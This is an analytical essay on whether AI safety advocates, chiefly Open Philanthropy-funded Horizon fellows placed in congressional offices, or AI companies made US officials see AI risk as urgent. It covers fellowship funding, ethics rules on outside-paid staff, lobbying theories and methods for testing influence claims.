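# Did safety advocates or AI companies make officials feel that AI was urgent?

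## Who advises officials on AI, and who pays the advisers

During 2023, officials in Washington and London began to treat advanced artificial intelligence as a danger that called for early action. They were concerned about fraud, bias and jobs, and also about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death, human extinction or the loss of human control over AI systems. There are two competing explanations for this change. One is that it came from the developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most advanced models and whose chiefs briefed officials in person. The other is that it came from a safety-advocacy network of foundations, fellowships, think tanks and campaign groups that share funders and press governments to act on catastrophic risk.

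### The two accounts

The case that AI companies made officials feel AI was urgent starts with the companies' products and their knowledge of what was coming. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and an official who wanted to know what the next model might do had few people to ask outside the companies training it. Company chiefs could also get meetings with presidents and committee chairs, which junior advisers on one-year placements usually could not. Their warnings were hard to ignore because they seemed to go against the companies' own interests. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whose company sold such models, told a Senate subcommittee that government should license the most powerful ones.

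The rival account became widely known in October 2023 through a Politico article. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. On this account, fellows have more influence than a chief executive who visits for an hour, because they spend a year in the office, answer the member's questions and may draft the bill. Open Philanthropy had also started early, closing its first call for fellows on 15 September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Fortune called the influence covert. This is fair in that there is little public record of who worked where, but Open Philanthropy advertised the programme on its website.

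Which account is right affects how much weight officials' alarm deserves. People often cite the worry of presidents and senators as a sign that the danger is real, but this inference works only if the officials judged for themselves. If ten offices took their view from the same briefings, their agreement adds little to what the briefers already believed. Tracing the alarm to a lobby would not show that AI is safe, since a belief can be true whatever its origin. The likely bias also depends on who did the advising. A developer may gain from licensing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and from a reputation for building something powerful. A foundation has no product to sell, but it may have been publicly committed for years to the view that the risk is grave, and it chooses whom to fund.

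Safety advocates and AI companies were never fully separate. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

### How a congressional office gets technical advice

Members of Congress vote on many subjects but have small staffs, so the aide who handles technology often handles several unrelated subjects as well. Congress once had its own technical adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote long studies for committees, but Congress cut off its funding in 1995. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office still do research for members, but with less support. *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites Kevin Kosar,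 a former analyst at the research service, who wrote that Congress had cut its research and analytical staff by about a third over 40 years.

Outsiders fill the gap. Lobbyists bring analysis and draft text along with their requests. Think tanks send reports and brief staff in private, and they get access even though they have no campaign money to offer. Hall and Deardorff (2006) observe in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that offices regularly call such groups to testify and sometimes seek them out. Hearings put expert testimony on the record, but committees pick the witnesses, so a hearing can reflect what its chair already thinks as easily as it can inform the members.

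Fellows do the work of staff while someone else pays them, and offices compete for them. In its 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy reported that TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, had received seven placement offers for each fellow in 2020, and that 100 offices had wanted the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019. These figures suggest that offices wanted free expert labour well before most of them worried about AI, though Open Philanthropy had a reason to quote encouraging numbers to applicants.

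Open Philanthropy modelled its *Technology Policy Fellowship* partly on these schemes. For placements starting in 2023, it offered $105,000 a year to most fellows and $70,000 to junior ones, plus $15,000 towards health care. Congressional fellows would train full-time for three weeks and then have three more to find an office. Their expected duties included drafting legislation, preparing for hearings and building coalitions. All 15 finalists in the first year found a host.

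The programme then passed to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit whose co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had run it inside Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts decide together what the fellows work on, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that it refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Some of the work he described was unrelated to catastrophe, such as that of a fellow who helped run a federal programme that provided free COVID home tests and masks.

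His answer covers instruction but not how people are selected. In the call for 2023, Open Philanthropy named the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology among its top priorities and asked for applicants with an interest or expertise in those effects. A funder that recruits on that basis has little need to tell anyone what to think. But the host office makes the final choice and can take somebody else if it has no interest in the subject.

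### How an outside body may lawfully pay a fellow

In 1977 the House banned "unofficial office accounts", and its ethics committee read the ban as covering donated services as well as money. The commission behind the rule wanted to keep official and private funds strictly separate, according to a 1990 letter reprinted in the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). Fellowships are an exception if the programme mainly benefits the fellow's education and gives special interests no undue advantage. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the posts.

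The House Ethics Committee also tells offices not to give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. It gives the example of a drug company scientist whose employer keeps paying her while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her help as long as she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company.

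That example involves a firm with profits at stake. It fits poorly with a foundation that wants government to act on catastrophic risk, because a fellow who drafts an AI safety bill earns the foundation no money but advances its goal. The manual does not settle whether this counts as an indirect benefit. Tim Stretton of POGO thinks the arrangement is improper and describes it as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The conflict he identifies is serious, but calling the fellows industry staff assumes that the foundation and the companies want the same thing, which is partly what is in dispute.

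Enforcement in the House is weak. House rules technically cannot bind people the House does not employ, so its Ethics Committee only recommends that offices get fellows to agree to behave creditably.

The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone from outside government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside source pays someone who serves for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who pays and how much when the service begins, every quarter, and when it ends. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), the form for these reports, shows that this requirement remains in force.

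Compliance has been patchy. POGO reviewed all 2,014 forms on file in April 2016 and found that about 27 percent lacked the source of the fellow's pay and about 24 percent lacked the amount. The House had no such records. Even a complete form can mislead. One fellow's form listed the governing board of the University of California as the source of his pay, but the senator he served later said that he had come from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the university managed. The same problem could affect AI fellows. Open Philanthropy paid some of them directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, so a researcher who searches Senate forms for the foundation's name could miss people it funded.

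Federal agencies can borrow staff from state governments, universities and certain nonprofits under a different law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act does not authorize placements in the offices of senators or representatives. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines "Federal agency" to cover executive agencies, military departments, courts and a list of legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. House and Senate offices are not on the list. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is unlikely to qualify.

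A nonprofit can lend staff to a federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act only if its principal functions include advice, research, education or related services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency certifies this itself after looking at the nonprofit's bylaws and tax status, and OPM, the federal personnel office, does not have to approve individual assignments. The eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires the person to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the lending body, and both sides to sign an agreement. An assignment lasts up to two years and may be extended by up to two more. The agency and the nonprofit decide whether the agency repays the salary, so a nonprofit may bear the whole cost of someone who works inside a department.

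A new recruit could not meet the 90-day condition just by completing a training course. This may be one reason Open Philanthropy routed some pay through other organisations to suit the host.

### Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and the network

Effective altruism is a loosely organised movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The news agency AFP traced it to the philosopher Peter Singer in an account carried by The Standard of Hong Kong in October 2026. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to measure what charities achieve, and two years later the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income.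 The movement's main causes are now global poverty, farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. The last, which includes risks from AI, is the most contested.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell and got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Groups involved in AI policy do different jobs. Horizon runs a fellowship. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University is a think tank, and Zwetsloot, who helped to launch it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. RAND, a much older research institute, has hosted Horizon fellows. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's head, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. Campaign groups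 appeal to the public and press for particular laws, and political committees spend money on elections. American tax law keeps campaigning and election spending partly separate from the other work, because a charity may lobby only within limits and may not back candidates.

The movement's members disagree, sometimes about basic strategy. A commenter in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a thread on the movement's discussion forum, cites the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions do not want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they fear losing influence. Horizon has also taken money from other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

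Many people whom reporters place in or near the network also reject the label of effective altruist. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, though Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister. The label is a political liability, since The Standard reports that many in the Trump administration blame the movement for exaggerated fears about AI. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a denial is sincere or prudent. Grants and employment records are better evidence of who belongs, though taking a grant does not commit anyone to the donor's opinions.

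### Two theories of influence

Scholars have studied comparable cases for decades, and two of their theories lead to different expectations about AI.

The first is Hall and Deardorff's, which treats lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, and has too little time and staff to make progress on all of them. Information and labour from a friendly group act like a matching grant, so that each hour the office gives to the group's issue achieves more. The office then does more on that issue, although nobody in it has changed their mind. Hall and Deardorff use this to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on allies, which looks wasteful if the purpose is to buy votes or change minds.

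An outside-funded fellow is a nearly pure example of such a subsidy. If the theory holds here, fellows went mainly to members who were already uneasy about AI, and helped them produce more bills, letters and hearings than they could have managed alone. Losing the fellow would slow the office down, but the member would be no less worried about AI. Likewise, a developer's lobbyists would spend their time with offices that already agreed with the developer. A count of AI bills would then overstate how many people either side had persuaded.

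However, the theory takes legislators' preferences as given, and in early 2023 probably few members of Congress had a settled view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change preferences, under conditions they consider uncommon. A new and highly technical subject may well meet those conditions.

The second theory was developed for such subjects. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, describes "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. According to the abstract, officials who face a complex problem under uncertainty turn to specialists, and how the specialists represent the problem can shape what governments take their own interests to be. If this theory applies to AI, officials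 should become alarmed after contact with the experts, and those who had no prior view should become the most alarmed. They should also adopt the experts' account of how AI could go wrong and the remedies the experts propose.

Internal quarrels would not rule the network out as an epistemic community. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against shared rivals. It is less clear whether a class of fellows counts as expert, since Open Philanthropy expected most of them to have no policy experience. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most research on these communities looks narrowly at groups of scientists, often in single case studies. Such studies can show that experts and officials came to agree, but they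 are poorly suited to showing what the officials would have thought without the experts.

Haas's theory could apply to the companies as well as the network. Some scientists at the developers share the beliefs about catastrophic risk of the people whom the foundations fund, and an official who heard the argument from both may not remember who made it first. Both theories could also be right at different times, with experts shaping opinion while the subject was new and fellows later supplying labour to offices that had already made up their minds. The most useful evidence is therefore what an office did before its first fellow arrived. If it had already produced speeches or bills about catastrophic risk, that points to a subsidy. If it first expressed alarm some months into the placement, in the terms that the fellow's professional circle uses, that points to persuasion, unless the office also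 encountered a new model or received a company briefing in the same months.

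## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The claim that safety advocates made officials feel AI was urgent can mean at least four things. The weakest version is that the safety-advocacy network had access to officials. A stronger version is that the network supplied arguments that officials went on to use. A third, stronger again, is that these arguments changed what officials believed. The strongest is that the network changed officials' beliefs more than the developers did. Only the strongest version is about which side was mainly responsible, but much of the public evidence concerns access.

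### Why access does not establish influence

Access is the easiest to show, because there are records of meetings, placements and witnesses. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* treats access as having little value to an interest group beyond the chance to influence later steps, such as the drafting of bills. A person with access may also be working on something other than AI, like the fellow who helped run the federal programme for COVID tests.

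Evidence about who supplied the arguments takes more work to gather, and it differs between public comments and hearings. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal notices about AI. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, and found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. A researcher could therefore make either side look like the main supplier of arguments by choosing which channel to count. Neither count shows what officials believed afterwards, and Tran and colleagues say they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators.

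Legislators can also hear an argument from someone they know and do nothing about it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments with working lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed randomly chosen legislators on some of 16 veterans' bills. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, in their offices. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3 percent of the bills on which nobody had briefed them. In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding. The emails had no detectable effect on whether the legislators tweeted their support.

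A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same briefing to other legislators, and they cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. If legislators trust a briefing because it comes from staff, fellows, who also work as staff, may persuade where lobbyists fail. But the staffer happened to draw some of the more popular bills, and once Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect fell to 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1), which could easily be chance. All the bills were also far advanced and on familiar subjects. Lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when a legislature is still setting its agenda, as Congress was with AI in early 2023.

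To show that the network changed beliefs more than the developers did, a researcher has to study both equally closely. One who traces every fellow but no company briefings will find that the fellows mattered more. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) also points out that lobbying on opposite sides can cancel out. If company lobbyists spent a year telling a worried senator to relax, and advocates kept him worried, his views would not change even though the advocates had made a difference.

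### How to measure urgency

Seeing a risk as urgent means believing that it is both grave and near, and an official can believe one without the other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals, covered the two beliefs separately. The median respondent's best guess was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would arrive by 2032. On a separate question, 40 percent gave at least a five percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

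The claim also needs to specify the kind of danger. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where one member worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots and another asked about pornographic images that use a person's likeness. Both concerns may be urgent, but neither is about catastrophic risk.

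Public statements are the most plentiful evidence. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model to search for every member of Congress's statements on AI and another to score them. It scored taking AGI seriously separately from fearing human extinction, which is a strength. Roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and several of these worried only about losing a race with China. But the author calls the scores noisy, and most of the quotations are undated, so they don't show whether a member spoke before or after meeting safety advocates or AI companies. The search also found nothing substantial from 151 members, who could have been calm, uninformed or cautious.

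Hearing questions have exact dates, and they show what a member chose to ask when experts were available. But aides often write the questions, and if the aide is a fellow with outside funding, a question may reflect the fellow's beliefs rather than the member's. The choice of witnesses also shapes what members ask.

Bills take effort and commit the sponsor to a specific remedy. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His announcement is good evidence of alarm in one office. A count of bills across Congress is much weaker evidence of alarm, because it mixes such proposals with minor ones and may partly reflect how much outside help each office had.

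Staff surveys can reach people who never speak in public, but many measure something other than urgency. In Punchbowl News' *Canvass AI*, a survey of Capitol Hill, 13 percent of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year. An aide who was very worried about AI but doubted Congress would act could have given the same answer as one who was not worried at all. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57 percent of aides in another survey wanted a mixture of federal and state regulation, which concerns who should regulate AI, not how soon.

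Even a survey with the right questions can mislead. The Institute for Security and Technology began collecting answers for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* on 30 April 2026, right after Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, appeared. Without an earlier round for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the concern was new. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns of catastrophic AI risk, also supported the survey, according to the announcement *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The group is one of the parties whose influence is in dispute, so its funding could have biased the survey, though this does not make the answers wrong.

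Only interviews let researchers ask officials directly what changed their minds, but Dür gives several reasons to distrust the answers. Groups exaggerate their influence to impress members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Officials like to appear independent, and what people now believe affects how they remember the past. In European trade policy, campaign groups told researchers that business had the real influence, while business lobbyists said the same of campaign groups. Safety advocates and AI companies might well credit each other in the same way.

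### Coding what members of Congress say

A researcher can make statements comparable by recording the same five things about each one, along with its date:

- the danger: catastrophic, other or unclear;
- whether the speaker treats it as a serious prospect;
- whether the speaker places it now or within a few years;
- whether the speaker asks for no action, action in general or a specific measure;
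- whom the speaker credits.

Two people should code each statement separately, without knowing whether the office had a fellow or had met a company.

Three statements illustrate this. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said that Congress should not ignore people like "Dr. Hinton" who worry about the end of humanity, even if the chance were one in a thousand. (Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023.) Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said, "The urgency here demands action", and that the future was "here and now". *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes both men. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii told a witness named Beall that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats "that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is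 waking up to AGI* reports the exchange.

| Member | Danger | Serious | Near | Action | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer | Catastrophic | Yes | Not stated | General | Hinton |
| Blumenthal | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | General | Nobody |
| Tokuda | Catastrophic | Yes | Yes | None | Beall |

None of these statements alone meets the full definition of urgency. Beyer gives no date, and his argument would apply equally to a danger a century away. Blumenthal uses the word "urgency", so a keyword search would rank him first, but he does not name a danger in the quoted lines. Tokuda comes closest, but she was addressing a witness and may have been repeating the witness's testimony, as members often do before asking a question. A researcher would need several dated statements from each member, and preferably a bill or a vote.

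Jack Clark of Anthropic testified at the same hearing, but the commentator thezvi complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark had stressed lesser concerns and passed up chances to describe the larger ones. Tokuda is therefore more likely to have taken her wording from Beall, which supports the claim that he supplied an argument. We would need to know what she thought the day before to show that he changed her mind, and we would need to show that he belonged to the safety-advocacy network to credit that network.

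### Six ways an office could have become alarmed

Suppose a researcher can date an office's alarm to a particular month. If advocates caused it directly, the office's first contact with them should come before its first alarmed statement. The statement should use the scenarios and remedies in the advocates' papers, and any company briefing should come later. If AI companies caused it, a company briefing should come first, and officials may know details that only the company had, such as unpublished test results.

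Developers can also influence officials through advocates. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and the other of "humanity against time" towards superintelligence. He supported the warning by pointing out that the architects of these systems were buying remote bunkers. Tokuda credited Beall, but part of Beall's case rested on what developers had said and done. Evidence of this path would be a company statement or finding, then an advocate's document that uses it, then an official repeating the advocate's version.

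In the opposite case, advocates persuade people at the companies, who then brief officials. The office's records would list only meetings with companies, even though the ideas had appeared years earlier in the advocates' writings. This could have happened, since Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI early on, but the funding doesn't show that it did. When influence passes through both groups, asking which had more may be pointless, because the official might have heard nothing if either had been missing.

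An outside event might have alarmed advocates, companies and officials at the same time. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers in both parties proposing AI policies after high-profile cyber incidents raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. If events like these were the cause, we should expect officials to cite them, and offices that neither advocates nor companies had contacted to become alarmed at about the same time as the rest.

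Finally, officials who were already alarmed may have gone looking for advisers. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, and he has said he became much more worried about AI over five years. If a member like Foster took on a fellow, the office would have both a fellow and an alarmed member, just as it would if the fellow had caused the alarm. Only the office's earlier actions, such as asking for help with AI, would show whether the alarm came first.

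These explanations can be true together. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), David Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, a senator frightened by a new AI model could hire a fellow, who then makes the fear more specific. Evidence that the fellow influenced the senator would not be evidence that the model didn't.

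### Process tracing

Process tracing means testing a causal claim in one case by checking for the evidence that each step in the claim would have left. Collier sorts these tests by whether a claim must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A claim that fails a "hoop" test is false, but passing doesn't rule out rival claims. For example, if advocates alarmed a senator, their ideas must have reached her office before she became alarmed. Passing a "smoking gun" test nearly proves the claim, and failing it weakens the claim only modestly. An example would be a dated note in which the senator tells an aide that an advocate's briefing changed her mind. Few officials write such notes, so the lack of one means little. "Straw in the wind" evidence makes a claim only slightly more or less likely. A "doubly decisive" test would confirm one claim and eliminate the others,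 but such evidence is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods.

The categories are less distinct in practice. A hoop test can eliminate a claim only if the records are good enough to show that contact did not happen, and the records on House fellows are not good enough. Dür warns that researchers often treat a gap in the record as proof that a group had no influence, when the lobbying took place in private. He therefore expects process tracing to underestimate influence. Checking instead whether a group got what it wanted tends to overestimate influence, since a group can get what it wanted by luck.

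Apparently decisive evidence also needs checking against dates. In September 2026 Sanders cited a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, and said that the people building AI admitted it could threaten humanity. He said "that is why" he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. But he had already announced the legislation on 3 September, and, according to the same article, Representative Greg Casar had joined him in the effort the week before. Coxon's warning therefore came too late to have prompted the bill, though similar admissions by company leaders may well have influenced Sanders.

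### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. Suppose a hypothetical senator's office is alarmed about AI and has a fellow paid by the safety-advocacy network. For simplicity, assume that either the network caused the alarm or the office was alarmed first, and that each explanation starts with a probability of 0.5.

Suppose also that a fellow would be present with probability 0.9 if the network had caused the alarm, and with probability 0.7 if the office had been alarmed first, since alarmed offices want expert help. Because the two explanations started out equally likely, finding a fellow raises the probability that the network caused the alarm from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. The increase is small, even though 0.9 is high, because it depends on the ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, which is only about 1.3 to 1.

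Finding no fellow would have been stronger evidence. The probability of finding none is 0.1 if the network was responsible and 0.3 if it was not, so the probability that the network was responsible would have fallen to 0.25.

Suppose a paragraph from an advocate's draft reappears in the senator's final bill, and we want to know whether the advocate wrote it. Reporters have raised a similar question, on a larger scale, about RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI. Say that a match this close would appear with probability 0.4 if the advocate wrote the paragraph, and 0.05 if someone else did and the resemblance came from chance or a shared source. If the odds start even, a match raises the probability that the advocate wrote it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. The absence of a match would lower it only to about 0.39, because staff often rewrite what they receive.

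It would take nine independent clues as weak as the fellow's presence to shift belief as much as the matching paragraph does. A fellow, a think-tank briefing and an invitation for an advocate to testify are closer to a single clue if one worried senator arranged all three.

The figure of 0.56 concerns why the senator became alarmed, while 0.89 concerns who wrote a paragraph. An office that was already alarmed would also welcome a ready-made draft, so finding the advocate's paragraph in the bill is weak evidence that the network caused the alarm, even though it nearly proves who wrote the text. If an office alarmed by the network would use such a draft with probability 0.4, and an office alarmed beforehand would do so with probability 0.35, finding the paragraph raises the probability that the network caused the alarm from 0.5 to only 0.53.

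## What the 2023 reporting on funded fellows established

On 13 October 2023 Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology industry lobbying, about fellows working on AI in Washington with Open Philanthropy funding. Other outlets soon repeated its findings. Bordelon showed that outside-funded fellows held posts close to the people writing AI policy and had some role in work on bills. He did not show that any official thought differently about AI after a fellow arrived.

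### The offices Politico named

The fellows attracted attention largely because of whom they worked for. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI with the help of three senators: Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Fortune's summary of the article. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who had recently announced plans for licensing, also had a fellow. That fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI.

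Politico found others at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee. A summary of the article by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, adds two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It also shows that Politico's list included both current and former fellows. A former fellow may by then have been an ordinary employee paid by the host, so we cannot tell from the list how many people in government Open Philanthropy was paying at any one time.

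Politico also reported that two fellows attended the AI Insight Forum in September 2023, where Schumer's group heard from the heads of technology companies. Aides often sit in on such meetings. A senator who left the forum worried could have been influenced by either the fellows or the executives.

Some of the fellows spent little time on AI. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and the one at Senate Commerce worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories and research in the United States. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk has reasons to care about both subjects, but neither fellow's work does much to explain why officials became worried about AI.

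### What the funder's records confirm

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the fellowship in 2022. According to the grant record on the foundation's website, it recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first class, to be split between the fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of running the programme. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows.

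The record also names every fellow and host. It includes four of the hosts on Politico's list: Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Defense Department's policy office, and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Politico also lists Rounds, Young, Blumenthal, the State Department and the House Science Committee, but the record does not. Their fellows presumably came with the 2023 class. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites Horizon's website as its source on Blumenthal's fellow.

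The Defense Department placement may not have been an AI placement. In its biographies of the first class, Open Philanthropy lists that fellow under biosecurity and describes her as an international lawyer who specialised in nonproliferation. If Politico counted her, its total for AI fellows in agencies is one too high. But Horizon may also have sent an AI fellow to the department in 2023, in which case the total needs no correction.

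Ten of the 15 fellows in the first class worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the AI fellows went to think tanks, two to Congress and one to an agency. The programme therefore had three AI fellows in the federal government when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That is a small number to explain a change of mood across Washington, even with two of them in the Senate. But fellows at think tanks could reach officials too, since Open Philanthropy expected the more experienced ones to brief policymakers. The 2023 class also added more people during the year attitudes changed.

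According to the biographies, three of the 15 fellows had worked at institutes that study extreme risks: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and the Center on Long-Term Risk. All three went to think tanks. Heinrich's fellow, Max Katz, was an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, helping the Department of Energy use its supercomputers. The Senate Commerce fellow had researched the ethics of AI and had been a consumer protection paralegal. Another fellow joined a project on equity in civic technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology, work similar to what critics accused the network of crowding out.

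A career history is weak evidence of what someone believes about AI. The programme's application form asked about that more directly.

### Did the funder choose people who agreed with it?

In 2021, after applicants asked what they would have to write, Open Philanthropy posted the application questions. Applicants had to propose a specific policy idea for the US government to pursue and explain how their own plans fitted the foundation's aims for technology's effects on society. The foundation explained how its programme differed from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships by saying it was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. When it recruited a second class in 2022, it again looked for applicants sufficiently aligned with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks.

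Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment, according to the Washington Examiner. This is consistent with the 2021 form, because Open Philanthropy wrote the form and Horizon was describing the programme it now runs. Horizon could also select people for their interest in a subject without asking for their position on it. In practice, interest and position are hard to separate, because somebody who gives up a year to work on the long-term effects of AI probably thinks those effects matter more than the average aide does, whichever policies they favour.

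In Open Philanthropy's reply to Politico, spokesperson Mike Levine said that Horizon had begun the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until it could set up its own legal entity and pay fellows directly. He added that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, dates the tax authority's ruling on Horizon to 2022, which supports his account of how the fellowship began.

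The second part is harder to reconcile with the foundation's website. In its call for fellows to start in 2023, Open Philanthropy wrote throughout as the organisation running the programme. It promised to introduce applicants to hiring managers, and said a placement could be extended only if the foundation, the fellow and the host agreed. Perhaps the consultants did all this work in the foundation's name, which would make Levine's statement accurate. But the foundation had published the criteria that the consultants applied, and donors do not usually have a say in whether someone's placement in a senator's office is extended.

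### The critics' case

Tim Stretton of POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner printed his remark about the AI industry placing its staff in Congress with the word "industry" in brackets, which indicates that an editor added it. Stretton's meaning is less clear without the word, but adding it makes the fellows sound like company employees.

Horizon responds that the host organisation entirely drives a fellow's work. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that fellows take orders from donors, but it does not address another possibility, suggested by Stretton's concern, that a fellow with strong views and a busy boss can shape a bill without any orders. A host can dismiss a fellow's suggestions, but it is badly placed to judge which ones to dismiss if it took on the fellow because nobody else in the office understood AI.

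AI researchers made a different criticism, telling Politico that the network's attention to existential risk was distracting from more urgent problems. Politico also reported a fear that this focus would divert Congress from immediate rules "that would tie the hands of tech firms". If that fear was justified, the network was helping the developers, intentionally or not.

This is plausible, because committees have limited time. But it assumes that Congress would otherwise have passed such rules, and Congress had a long record of not regulating technology companies before any fellow arrived. The licensing that Blumenthal proposed would also restrict developers, perhaps more than a rule on bias would. To support the charge, a reporter would need to find an office that dropped work on fraud or discrimination once it had a fellow. In the first class at least, some fellows were working on those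 subjects.

Lazzaro treats the fellowship as another example of Silicon Valley seeking influence, and mentions it alongside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times the cost of the first class of fellows. The companies clearly had more money to spend on persuasion, but they were lobbying on many issues, including tax and privacy, and they may well have wanted officials to worry less about AI.

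### How far the findings go

Nearly everything Politico found supports only the weakest of the four versions of the claim about safety advocates, that they had access to officials.

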